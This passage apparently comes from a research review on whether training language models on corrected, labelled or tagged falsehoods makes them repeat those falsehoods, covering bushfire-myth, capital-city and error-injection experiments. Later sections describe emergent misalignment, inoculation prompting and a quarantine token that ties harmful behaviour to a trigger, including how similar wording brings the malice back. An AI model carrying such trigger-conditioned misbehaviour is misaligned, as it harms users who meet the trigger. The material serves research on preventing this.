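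Although the corrected posts were true, training on them did cause one clear problem. Half of the answers from these models gave a wrong number of people charged over deliberate fires, compared with 2 of 36 answers from models trained on neutral text. A typical answer said that police had charged 14 people. The models had learned to talk about charges without learning how many there were, whereas the neutral models seldom mentioned them. A developer who counted only arson assertions would miss these errors.

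### Did the corrected posts repeat the myth?

How to interpret 3 against 1 for labelled falsehoods depends on whether the corrected posts repeated the myth. A post that said "It is false that police arrested 183 people for arson; they charged 24" would repeat it, while a post that said only that police charged 24 people would not. The difference matters because *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) found that models memorised false statements about as strongly when they retracted them in their own reasoning as when they did not.

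The corrected posts were most likely rewrites of the claim rather than denials of it. Tian and Rizoiu say that the count and the legal wording changed together, which sounds like a rewrite, and they excluded the one post in their sources that rebutted the claim. When asked for a news brief, the three models trained on corrected posts wrote plain statements about charges and legal action, and none of them denied anything. Models trained on 100 denials would probably have produced some denials.

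If so, the corrected posts correspond to "correction alone" in the formula for the exposure effect, and the study has no group for "claim plus correction". The gap between 15 and 3 is the difference between training on a falsehood and training on the truth. Training on a labelled falsehood might give a result anywhere between the two, or possibly outside them. The difference between 3 and 1 shows only that true text on the subject didn't noticeably encourage the myth, as one would expect. If the corrected posts did restate the claim, the same numbers would be evidence that labels help stop a model from repeating falsehoods, but I think this reading is less likely.

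### The number and the story

Only seven of the 15 assertions made after training on the false posts gave the number 183. The other eight put the number of people arrested for arson at 133, 18 or 13. Searching the models' answers for "183" would have missed those eight.

To find out which part of the posts led the models to learn the arrest story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the count and the wording separately. They again trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions they had written before training.

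| Passages | Asserted arson arrests | Gave the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people charged (true) | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the arrest story from the wording, with or without the inflated number, and could learn the number without the story. The pattern for arrests was similar on the 12 questions from the first experiment, with 14 and 16 assertions in 36 answers after the two arrest versions. (The versions also differed slightly in length, so wording wasn't quite the only thing that changed.)

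Models trained on the passages about arrests never gave the true account, that the people were charged, while models trained on passages about charges gave it in at least half of their answers. The passages about 24 arrests correct the number but keep the false story, just as the correction in the bridge and steelworks example fixes the date but keeps the false reason for building the bridge. Models trained on those passages still repeated the false story in more than half of their answers.

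But the arrest story is less false without the figure of 183. AAP FactCheck rejected the claim mainly because 183 was far above the number of people charged with deliberately lighting fires, which was 24. Many of those 24 may well have been arrested too, and an answer that says 13 people were arrested for arson understates the number charged. The annotators still counted that answer as asserting the myth. The finding that the models repeated the story without the number accurately describes what they wrote, but some of those answers would mislead a reader much less than the original posts did.

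A false number can also keep causing errors after the exact figure has disappeared from a model's answers. For the last column of the first table, Tian and Rizoiu asked each model 16 times, in different ways, how many people police had charged over deliberate fires. They compared each answer with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both above the true count of 24. Each comparison counts as a "decision", although the model doesn't make it. Sixteen questions, three models and two thresholds give 96 decisions, but each answer is counted twice, so they provide much less evidence than 96 separate answers would.

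About a quarter of the way through training, the models that read the false posts answered "183" in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, they gave that answer in 3. Yet their wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86, because most of the replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. The false posts can't fully explain this, since wrong decisions also rose in the neutral group, from 55 to 68, and those models often answered 133 too. Perhaps reading the real total of 183, as all the models had, raised their guesses.

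On this measure, models trained on the corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, compared with 68 for models trained on neutral text. But no model in any group gave the right number, 24, at the end of training, so any correct decision was based on a wrong number that happened to be low enough.

Putting the facts into the prompt worked better. When the question explained the difference between the kinds of police action, the models trained on false posts made no arson assertions in 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. Those models could evidently use correct information when the prompt supplied it, but this doesn't mean that they had unlearned the claim.

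### A false answer that doesn't reach the decision

Developers may discover a falsehood only after a model has learned it, and then train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tested this kind of correction with capital cities, using a game in which a model must use a capital without naming it.

In *Guess the Capital*, eight cards each name a city, and one of the cities is the capital of a given country. The model answers seven true-or-false questions about whether the capital is in a particular group of cards. A fixed rule then uses the answers to choose a card. Three correct answers would be enough to identify one card out of eight, so the four extra questions allow for mistakes. Choosing a card at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

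Before any correction, training on false statements changed the models' answers to direct questions far more than their choices in the game. Eight models were each trained on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each target country. When asked directly, they chose the false capital 96–100% of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true statements. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, gave the false capital in every direct test but still picked the right card on 85% of boards.

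One possible reason is that fine-tuning teaches a model to state a fact without making that fact available to later steps of its reasoning. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three models new facts, such as a person's change of citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, they got only about 30% of questions right if these needed one more step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. The part of the network that the second step draws on still mostly represented the old country. When Shi replaced that representation with one of the new country, accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-7B.

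Tian and Rizoiu saw something similar when they asked models trained on false capitals about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked only for the answer, one model gave Chile's currency as the peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "euro". Across 231 such questions, the models gave an answer belonging to the false city 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they didn't. A falsehood can therefore be absent from a model's short answers but appear when the model writes out its steps.

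The reverse gap also exists without training on false claims. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often leave a false claim uncorrected in a routine task after correcting it in isolation.

### Correcting the model afterwards

Training on other text without the false statements didn't make the models give the false capitals less often. In one experiment, they gave them in answer to 121 of 165 prompts before this training and 146 afterwards. Training on the true statements restored the right answers to direct questions. Its effect on the game depended on how the models had learned the falsehoods.

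In the first correction experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones about 11 countries. The false capitals were the real capitals of other countries in the set. Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on the true statements for as many steps as they had on the false ones. They gave the same correction to clean models, which they had never trained on the false statements.

| | Prefers the right capital | Picks the right card |
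|---|---|---|
| False training, before correction | – | 81.1–93.5% |
| False training, then correction | 96.4–100% | 6.5–17.1% (average 10.8%) |
| Clean model, same correction | – | 82.9–94.5% (average 88.4%) |

The corrected models gave the right capitals again on the usual test, but had become no better than chance at the game. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. On 696 boards, they chose the wrong card even though they preferred the right capital in all five versions of the direct question. Their true-or-false answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it wasn't.

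These models seem to have lost the ability to answer the game's questions, whereas people showing the continued influence effect fall back on the false claim itself. These models got only 39.1% right even on questions that put the true and the false capital in the same group, where believing the wrong one makes no difference. The corrected clean models got 86.1% of these right.

The loss appeared only after the correction, since the models had played well with the false capitals still in place. To check that the correction was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu compared it with an equal amount of further training that left out the target countries:

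effect = (correction − other training, after false training) − (correction − other training, clean model)

The results for the three runs were −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points. The corrected model was near chance in all three, so the smaller difference in the second run implies that the other training also reduced accuracy on the game, to no more than about 62%. Further training of any kind may therefore be risky for a model with this history, although correction was worse in all three runs. The study doesn't identify the mechanism.

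In the second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu *added* 1,000 false statements about each country to 465 true ones. The models still learned the false capitals. But after correction they preferred the right capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some clean models did worse than that after the same correction, so the false statements may not have caused the drop.

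The false capitals still affected the corrected models, which favoured the right capital by a much smaller margin than corrected clean models did. When told to play as if the false capital were right, they picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the clean models.

Text that pairs each myth with its correction is closer to the second experiment than to the first, because the truth is present from the start. Other work suggests that the proportion of true text matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on mixtures of true and false statements about the same facts. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when nine-tenths were. But none of these statements came with a label. Tian and Rizoiu's two experiments also differed in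 ways other than whether the true statements stayed in, and they don't attribute the better recovery only to keeping those statements.

The evidence for the collapse in the game is also limited. Tian and Rizoiu started with nine combinations of a model and a kind of fact, such as capitals or atomic numbers. Six dropped out because the models couldn't play the game well enough before any false training. In two of the remaining three, some or all of the clean models also fell below the required standard after correction, so the collapse couldn't be attributed to the false training. The one remaining combination used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three runs. The bushfire experiments have the same limits and cover a single family of claims.

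Correction after harmful training has worked better in a larger model. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chats. This kind of training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and 28.5% of this model's coherent answers to such questions were harmful. A short round of training on corrected medical answers cut the rate to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% after the same amount of training on ordinary chats. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well (2.5%). The quality of the model's medical advice recovered to about 75 out of 100, below the original model's 85.5.

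Epifano also compared ways of repairing the data before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate of harmful answers only to 26.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers gave a rate of 26.3%, and replacing half gave 14.1%. This gives developers who find false text in a training set a reason to replace it with the truth instead of just deleting it. It doesn't support keeping the false text alongside a correction, because Epifano's corrections replaced the bad answers.

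## Training on mistakes that are corrected at once

In an older experiment, by contrast, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems whose solutions contained many wrong steps, each corrected immediately. These models solved more problems than models trained on flawless solutions, and they seldom reproduced the mistakes unless the training text contained a very large number of them. The experiment shows that a model can train on errors without adopting them as answers, but these arithmetic errors had little in common with a myth.

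### Wrong steps and a BACK token

A computer program generated the problems and their solutions, so Ye and colleagues knew which steps were right. Each sentence of a solution works out one quantity, and any quantities it depends on must be known first. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity too early. To imitate this, the researchers inserted the start of a sentence about a quantity that couldn't be worked out yet, followed by a special BACK token that withdrew the unfinished sentence.

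Suppose that a school has 2 classrooms, each classroom has 3 desks and each desk holds 3 pens. A training solution in this style (simpler than the real ones) would read:

> Define pens per desk as p; so p = 3. Define pens in the school as BACK. Define pens per classroom as c; so c = 3 × 3 = 9. Define pens in the school as s; so s = 2 × 9 = 18.

The *insertion rate* r is the chance of inserting a wrong step before each correct one. After each wrong step, another could follow with the same chance, so the average number of wrong steps per correct step is r / (1 − r). This average is 0.25 when r is 0.2 and 1 when r is 0.5.

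Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models with more mistakes in their training data had fewer problems in it. In one set, the training problems needed at most 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. The table gives accuracy on these hardest problems, where a solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

| Insertion rate | Trained to predict the mistakes | Mistakes masked |
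|---|---|---|
| 0 (flawless solutions) | 78.3% | – |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| 0.1 | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.3% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 93.2% |

Each figure is the best of several runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Masking the mistakes made no consistent difference to accuracy here.

Ye and colleagues also counted how often the trained models used BACK. At an error rate of 0.2, the models retried fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems, whereas a 15-step solution in their training text would have contained almost four mistakes. At a rate of 0.5, they retried two to four times, compared with about 15 mistakes in a training solution of that length, and masking reduced the number of retries.

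Those retries are still mistakes that the models wrote. A model trained on flawless solutions can't withdraw a wrong step, so its correct solutions contain no wrong steps. Training at the highest rate therefore made models write more mistakes, though it also made their final answers more accurate. In the terms used for the bridge, the models mentioned the error more often but asserted it less.

### Why the mistakes did not become answers

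Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the mistakes were scattered across many different wrong steps. Suppose the insertion rate is 0.5 and, at some point in a solution, two possible next steps are correct and eight are wrong. Half of the training text continues with a correct step, so each correct step has a probability of 25% and each wrong step 6.25%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and always writes the most likely step will therefore always write a correct one.

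If the model instead picks steps in proportion to their probabilities (plain sampling), it will write a wrong one half the time. Developers usually choose something in between by setting a *temperature*, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so the correct steps total 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125 and the wrong ones total 8 × 0.0039 = 0.031. The chance of a wrong step falls to 0.031 / (0.125 + 0.031), or 20%.

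If one false step makes up all of the incorrect half of the training text, it has a probability of 50%, twice that of either correct step.

| How the model chooses | Chance of error, eight scattered mistakes | Chance of error, one repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| T = 0.5 | 20% | 67% |
| T = 0.25 | 1.5% | 89% |
| Always the most likely step | 0% | 100% |

The training text contains the same amount of error in both columns. Lowering the temperature suppresses the scattered mistakes but makes the repeated one more frequent.

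A myth belongs in the right-hand column. If a developer trains on thousands of copies of "The claim that the Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 is false", 1931 is the only year that follows "The claim that the Ansel Bridge opened in", so training pushes the probability of 1931 there towards 1. If every copy denied a different year, no single year would become much more likely. Ye and colleagues also generated new problems throughout training, so a model would hardly ever have been trained on the same mistake in the same problem twice.

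(The calculation is idealised. It predicts no retries at all from a model that always takes the most likely step. Real models choose words rather than whole steps, and several unlikely mistakes that begin with the same word can together outweigh a correct step. That may be why some retries remained.)

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and consistent errors, though without labels or corrections. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. The errors were random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. Such a rule gives different wrong answers to different problems but only one to each, much as the myth gives one wrong year for the bridge.

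Models with 86 million parameters, always writing the most likely next token, solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. Krestnikov also measured the correct solution's share of the total probability given to it and every wrong solution the program could have generated. This share would be 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text. It was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the false rule, so these models somewhat favoured the correct solution only when the errors were scattered. Models with 12 million parameters didn't favour the correct solution on this measure in either case, but still solved more problems after random errors (46.7% against 31.7%). This fits the table above, in which scattering the errors helps even though the correct steps have no more than half of the probability.

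Models can also tolerate some uncorrected errors in their training data. *Shape of Thought* (2025) used a training set in which a quarter of the machine-written solutions were wholly flawed. Training on this set still improved a model's reasoning more than training on correct solutions written by people, perhaps because the machine-written text was closer to what the model would have written anyway.

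The mistakes in Ye and colleagues' training data differed from myths in other ways. "Define pens in the school as BACK" gives no number, so it contains no false claim, and the same opening words are correct two sentences later. The problem also contains all the information needed to work out the next step, whereas a model can't work out from a question about the Ansel Bridge that it opened in 1954.

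A developer could test how much varying the mistakes matters for facts by training one model on a thousand different wrong years for the bridge and another on 1931 a thousand times. In both cases, each mistake would be withdrawn at once and followed by the correct year, 1954. None of the studies reported here ran that comparison.

### Adding the mistakes later

The results were much worse when the mistakes were introduced during fine-tuning, after a model's main training. Ye and colleagues took models trained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned them on the same data with mistakes. They used *low-rank fine-tuning*, which trains only small added matrices and which Raza and colleagues also used for immunization. Larger matrices brought no significant gain. With the smallest matrices and an insertion rate of 0.2, accuracy on the 23-operation problems fell from 78.3% to 59.4%.

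With the mistakes masked, accuracy fell only to 73.0%. So 13.6 of the 18.9 points lost came from training the model to write the mistakes, even though each was withdrawn at once. Masking had made little difference when training from scratch. Updating all the weights raised accuracy to 88.6%, but it took as much data as the original training.

The models could notice mistakes. A small classifier added to a model trained on error-free solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when the researchers made the model redo any step the classifier flagged, accuracy on a similar set of problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Slocum and colleagues' models likewise identified the disclaimers on false documents easily but still absorbed the documents' contents.

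Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, tried the BACK method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes database queries. Training all the weights on solutions with mistakes gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for flawless solutions. Low-rank fine-tuning on solutions with mistakes gave between 11.7% and 50.1%. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' result but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't train a low-rank model on flawless solutions. The low-rank method, rather than the mistakes, may have caused the lower accuracy.

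The labels also have to be accurate. Ye and colleagues tested an easier way to make mistakes: copying the opening of a later step from the same solution and putting BACK after it. Some of the copied steps were correct next steps. Models trained from scratch this way reached 88.3% on the hardest problems at an insertion rate of 0.1, but only 54.7% at 0.5. Masking barely helped (56.2%), which suggests that the damage came from learning to withdraw correct steps, not from learning to write wrong ones. Immunization risks similar over-rejection.

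### Did later studies count the mistakes?

At the highest insertion rate, accuracy went up even though the model made more mistakes, so the mistakes have to be counted to tell whether the training encourages them. Only one of the 2025 and 2026 studies found for this question counted them.

In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 89,000 maths solutions, each containing a wrong step, a comment on what was wrong and then a correct solution. They sorted the models' errors on a maths benchmark by type, before and after the training. Every type became rarer in both models they checked, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions made some types more common. The count probably includes only errors in failed solutions, not those that a model made and then fixed.

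Pan and colleagues also came close to measuring the effect of exposure to mistakes. Llama 3 8B scored 38.3% on the benchmark after training on the corrected mistakes and 31.8% after training on a similar number of correct solutions, also written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Including the errors therefore seems to have helped, although solutions with errors are longer and give the model more text to learn from.

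The timing of the correction mattered. Pan and colleagues normally cut off each wrong solution at its first wrong step. When they instead corrected it only after it had reached its wrong answer, the score dropped to 22.8%, well below the score for correct solutions alone. This is one comparison on one model, but it suggests that a false passage should be as short as possible before the correction begins. Slocum and colleagues' labelled false documents were much longer, at about a page each.

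The other studies measured how well models recover from mistakes, but not how many they make. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, trained models to continue from the first half of their own failed attempts, with that half masked. A 7-billion-parameter model then scored 37.5% on a hard maths competition, compared with 34.7% after the same amount of training on correct solutions. In another test, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions. The researchers take this as a sign of better self-correction, but the model may also have written the phrase more often because it made more mistakes.

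In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), training made correct repairs easier for a model to predict but didn't reliably help it recover from errors. The models already solved about nine in ten of the 20 to 25 test questions, so there was little room to improve. Raczkowska and colleagues reported that their model was less confident just before a BACK than just after it, but they didn't report how many times it used one.

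The most discouraging result comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models on multiplication and Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained masked mistakes, each followed by an admission and the right step. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication, and by about 10 points in Sudoku for two of the three models.

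The models had learned to spot planted mistakes much better than natural ones. In Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of the planted mistakes, but only 8% of those made by a copy of itself trained on flawless solutions. Unfamiliarity with the errors can't fully explain this gap, because in multiplication the planted mistakes included at least 95% of the exact errors that such copies made, and recognition still fell. When a model flagged a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again straight afterwards. It had learned to flag mistakes without becoming any less likely to repeat them. The planted mistakes were masked, so it had not been trained to write them.

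## Labels that tie a claim to a source or a prompt

In *conditional training*, a developer lets a model learn a false claim but tries to confine it to text that carries a particular mark, instead of teaching the model to reject the claim. The pretence chats may be an example, since the planted facts disappeared once the prompt was gone. Most experiments on conditional training concern habits, such as answering in Spanish or giving reckless advice, rather than facts. In many of them the mark kept the habit out of ordinary answers, but wording similar to the mark often brought it back.

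### One model, two distributions

A mark at the start of a document can affect every prediction after it, so a model can learn one distribution for marked text and another for unmarked text. Suppose a developer puts a mark, M, in front of every document that dates the Ansel Bridge to 1931. Training raises P(1931 | M, the document so far). A user's question doesn't contain M, so the developer hopes P(1931 | question) stays low.

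Whether the loss encourages this depends on the unmarked text. The table gives the lowest average loss on the date that a model can reach with and without using the mark.

| Training text | Ignores the mark | Uses the mark |
|---|---|---|
| All documents marked, all say 1931 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% marked (1931), 5% unmarked (1954) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half marked (1931), half unmarked (1954) | 0.69 | 0 |

In the first row, a model that writes 1931 everywhere fits the training text perfectly, so the loss doesn't push it to use that date only when the mark is present. If even a few unmarked documents give the true date, writing 1931 everywhere increases the loss. Slocum and colleagues' documents with warnings resemble those in the first row.

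Researchers have marked training text before. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, credit Korbak and colleagues (2023) and a later group with finding that descriptions added to the text during pretraining, a model's first and longest stage of training, can improve its later behaviour. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) reported a similar result for facts. When they put a fixed string in front of useful documents, their model answered questions about those documents better.

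### Sources with a track record

A label can also stand for a source. If one source has always been right and another always wrong, a model might absorb less from the second source's later claims. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented names for 4,000 famous people.

In the first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions with answers. Each definition consisted of a tag, an invented name and a real name, and meant something like "xyz is Cleopatra". The questions and answers used only the invented name, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen". Definitions and questions were always in separate documents. The tags were random strings with no prior meaning to the model. Definitions with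 the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

The second stage contained only new definitions, covering about 320 people for each tag, with no questions to show which definitions were right. When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call the differences in learning small but significant, and the result held across 20 runs. The gap was wider when they asked directly who xyz was.

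The tag affected how much the model used the unreliable definitions to answer questions, but it didn't stop the model from memorising them, since the model had learned to predict both sorts of definition equally well. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity during those answers couldn't identify which tag a name's definition had carried, so the model probably wasn't recalling the tag and then discounting the definition. More likely, the first stage had changed how each training step on a new definition affected the answers. Measurements of those steps partly support this, because steps on reliable definitions were more closely aligned with steps on the matching questions than steps on unreliable definitions were.

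The first stage also includes a rough measure of the exposure effect. Some invented names had a false definition with the unreliable tag, plus several correct answers. Others had only the correct answers. On further questions, the model did slightly worse on the names with a false definition. So a false statement did a little harm even though it came with a mark of unreliability and the rest of the training text contradicted it. (The model was still learning what the tag meant at that point, which may account for some of the harm.)

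Other versions of the experiment limit what a developer could expect from source tags:

- The tag worked best when it came before the real name. When it came last, it made no difference to direct questions about who the name stood for and had only a weak effect on the others. This supports the earlier suggestion to put a label before the claim.
- When each tag was right about its definitions only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on the facts. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.
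- In one test, a tag that the model had never seen did better than the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this, and it went away when they merged the two stages.

In a run without the first stage, the researchers used the plain English tags "is" and "is not". This is the closest any experiment in this section comes to a short labelled falsehood. The model absorbed the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when tested with direct questions about who someone was, but there was no such difference on indirect questions, such as which country the person had lived in. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick found a similar gap in people, whose answers to indirect questions showed less of a lasting effect from fact-checks.

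These results are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the apparent credibility of the sources in a document made little difference. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, a source's credibility came from how the text described it, whereas each of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags came with about a thousand definitions that the rest of the training text confirmed or contradicted. Also, as with the warnings, training on 40,000 documents about one claim could hide a small reduction in how much the model learns from each one. A developer who wants a model to discount a source should therefore probably show the source being wrong many times, not just describe it as unreliable, though the benefit may still be slight.

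### Asking for the unwanted trait

*Inoculation prompting* gives the mark a different meaning. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the very trait the model should not pick up, then removes the instruction when people use the model. (Raza and colleagues' "immunization" has a similar name, but there the model trains on refutations.)

Tan and colleagues first tried it with harmless traits. They fine-tuned models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, some of them with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B displayed just one of the traits afterwards, when prompted only to give a helpful and concise answer.

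| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None about either trait | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The second model mostly wrote in capitalised English, although its training text contained none. It had learned the trait that the instruction left out. The effect was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a concise answer, with 35% of this model's answers in capitalised English. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had an instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then reliably answered in French. When trained without the instruction, it used Spanish about 60% of the time.

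Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. The loss formula shows how this could work. A training step pushes up the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The push is then about a tenth as strong with the instruction (0.1 rather than 0.99).

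The same mechanism would explain why fine-tuning on the pretence chats didn't make the model believe the claims, although fine-tuning on claims with ordinary warnings did. An instruction to pretend that the Ansel Bridge opened in 1931 makes the date easy to predict, which a bare "false" doesn't do.

A further experiment supports the explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers only. When the prompt in this second stage was neutral, the model started answering in German when told "You are Bob" too, but when the prompt was "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt gave no protection if they skipped the first stage. So a label or prompt protects only if it makes the text predictable, which a meaningless one doesn't do. A similar test with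 Spanish and capital letters gave less clear results, because one of the two names worked much less well than the instruction it stood for.

A prompt used in training can keep a model from learning a trait even when it asks for the opposite. In one experiment, a copy of GPT-4.1 told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and training on them raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented this, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight to the word "owl", not to like the animal.

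The most practical use so far is in reducing harmful behaviour. Training a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, as the bad medical advice did in Epifano's experiment. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Training with an instruction that described the model as malicious almost eliminated the effect, and this also worked on two other sets of training data. A similar instruction that described neither malice nor faulty code did not work. But the protected models still wrote insecure code when given no instruction, so the instruction had suppressed the general trait it described without preventing the model from learning the specific content of the training text. This suggests that a general warning may not stop a model from repeating a specific false claim.

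### How narrow the tie is

A trait that doesn't appear under ordinary prompts may still be easy to bring out. Tan and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training instruction easily made their protected models malicious. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, including one that asked for secure code, also did this to some degree.

Tan and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier remedy that is similar to a label. Other researchers had shown that training a model on insecure code doesn't make it broadly malicious if the training examples say the code is for teaching. But when Tan and colleagues put a teaching context back into the prompt, a model trained this way gave some malicious answers, while the original model gave none. The teaching context had evidently become a cue for malicious behaviour.

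Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute part of this leakage to missing contrast. If every training example has the instruction, as in the first row of the table of losses, none shows the model what to do without it. Their remedy, *stratified inoculation*, keeps the instruction on all but a few clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In most of their tests, these clean examples made up 5% of the total, or about 250, and each appeared five times during training under various other prompts. Some of these prompts were neutral or irrelevant, and others asked for the opposite of the unwanted trait or told the model not to follow the instruction.

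The researchers tested this in six set-ups, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The unwanted traits ranged from writing in capitals to giving dangerous medical advice. In all six, when the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the models showed less of it than after plain inoculation. On average, this held for every kind of prompt tested, including negated instructions and kinds not used in training. Repeating the clean examples just as often but with the instruction attached helped less, so the contrast in prompts mattered as well as the extra clean text.

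One of their controls, a model trained for just as long on clean examples alone, matters for labelled falsehoods. Stratified inoculation did about as well as this control under the usual assistant prompt, but worse when averaged over all the prompts that didn't request the trait. Marking the bad text therefore worked almost as well as leaving it out. The bad examples also teach the wanted trait, which is a reason to accept the slightly worse result, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer who adds myths only to refute them.

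Leakage hardly changed when the researchers misplaced clean answers under the instruction, but it rose substantially when they misplaced bad answers among the clean examples. For a developer who marks false text, the equivalent danger is leaving a false document unmarked.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to tie misbehaviour more narrowly to the prompt by using a label with no other meaning, a new token that they added to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems misbehave in a quarantine context, which the token marks, and behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with the token in every prompt. The table shows how often the model gave harmful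 or otherwise misaligned answers when prompts did not include the token.

| Training and test prompt | Same topics as the advice | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mark in the fine-tuning prompts but never explained, ordinary test prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Mark explained beforehand, ordinary test prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Mark explained beforehand, similar words in the test prompt but no token | 38–51% | 27–37% |

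Explaining the mark more than halved the misbehaviour. But telling the model in ordinary English that it was in a similar mode undid much of the benefit, and one wording undid all of it on the training topics. Those wordings had no effect before the model was trained on the harmful advice, so they don't cause misbehaviour by themselves.

The researchers also trained models by reinforcement, which rewards answers instead of supplying examples to copy. These models often still behaved badly when the prompt negated the quarantine instruction or replaced the token with a synonym. The tie apparently depended more on the presence of certain words than on how the prompt used them. The strength of the bad behaviour under these altered prompts varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and between two sets of test questions, so one successful run is weak evidence that a mark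 will confine the behaviour to the intended prompts.

When the training questions came with formatting instructions, reinforcement also unintentionally tied the bad behaviour partly to those instructions. Adding them to a test question made the behaviour more common.

The method seems hard to tune. Models with 30 and 550 billion parameters showed little or mixed benefit. When O'Brien and colleagues varied the number of explanatory documents, results were best at 300 million tokens and worse again at 1.8 billion. Plain inoculation prompting, which needs no new token or extra documents, did better on the training topics and about equally well elsewhere.

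### Believing whatever the tag contains

Sutradhar and Roger put a masked block stating a false fact before each training document, as part of an attempt to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a facts tag in its prompt, including claims it had never trained on. A warning label has the opposite purpose, but their project tests the same ability to learn from many documents what a mark means for the text it accompanies.

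The ability improved steadily with the number of facts in training. On simple questions about new false claims in the tag, the belief rate of Sutradhar and Roger's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 9% before training to 65% after 100 training facts and 86% after 10,000. Beyond about 100 documents per fact, adding more did not help. The effect was shallower in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose answers agreed with the claims about as often but usually cited the prompt as their source.

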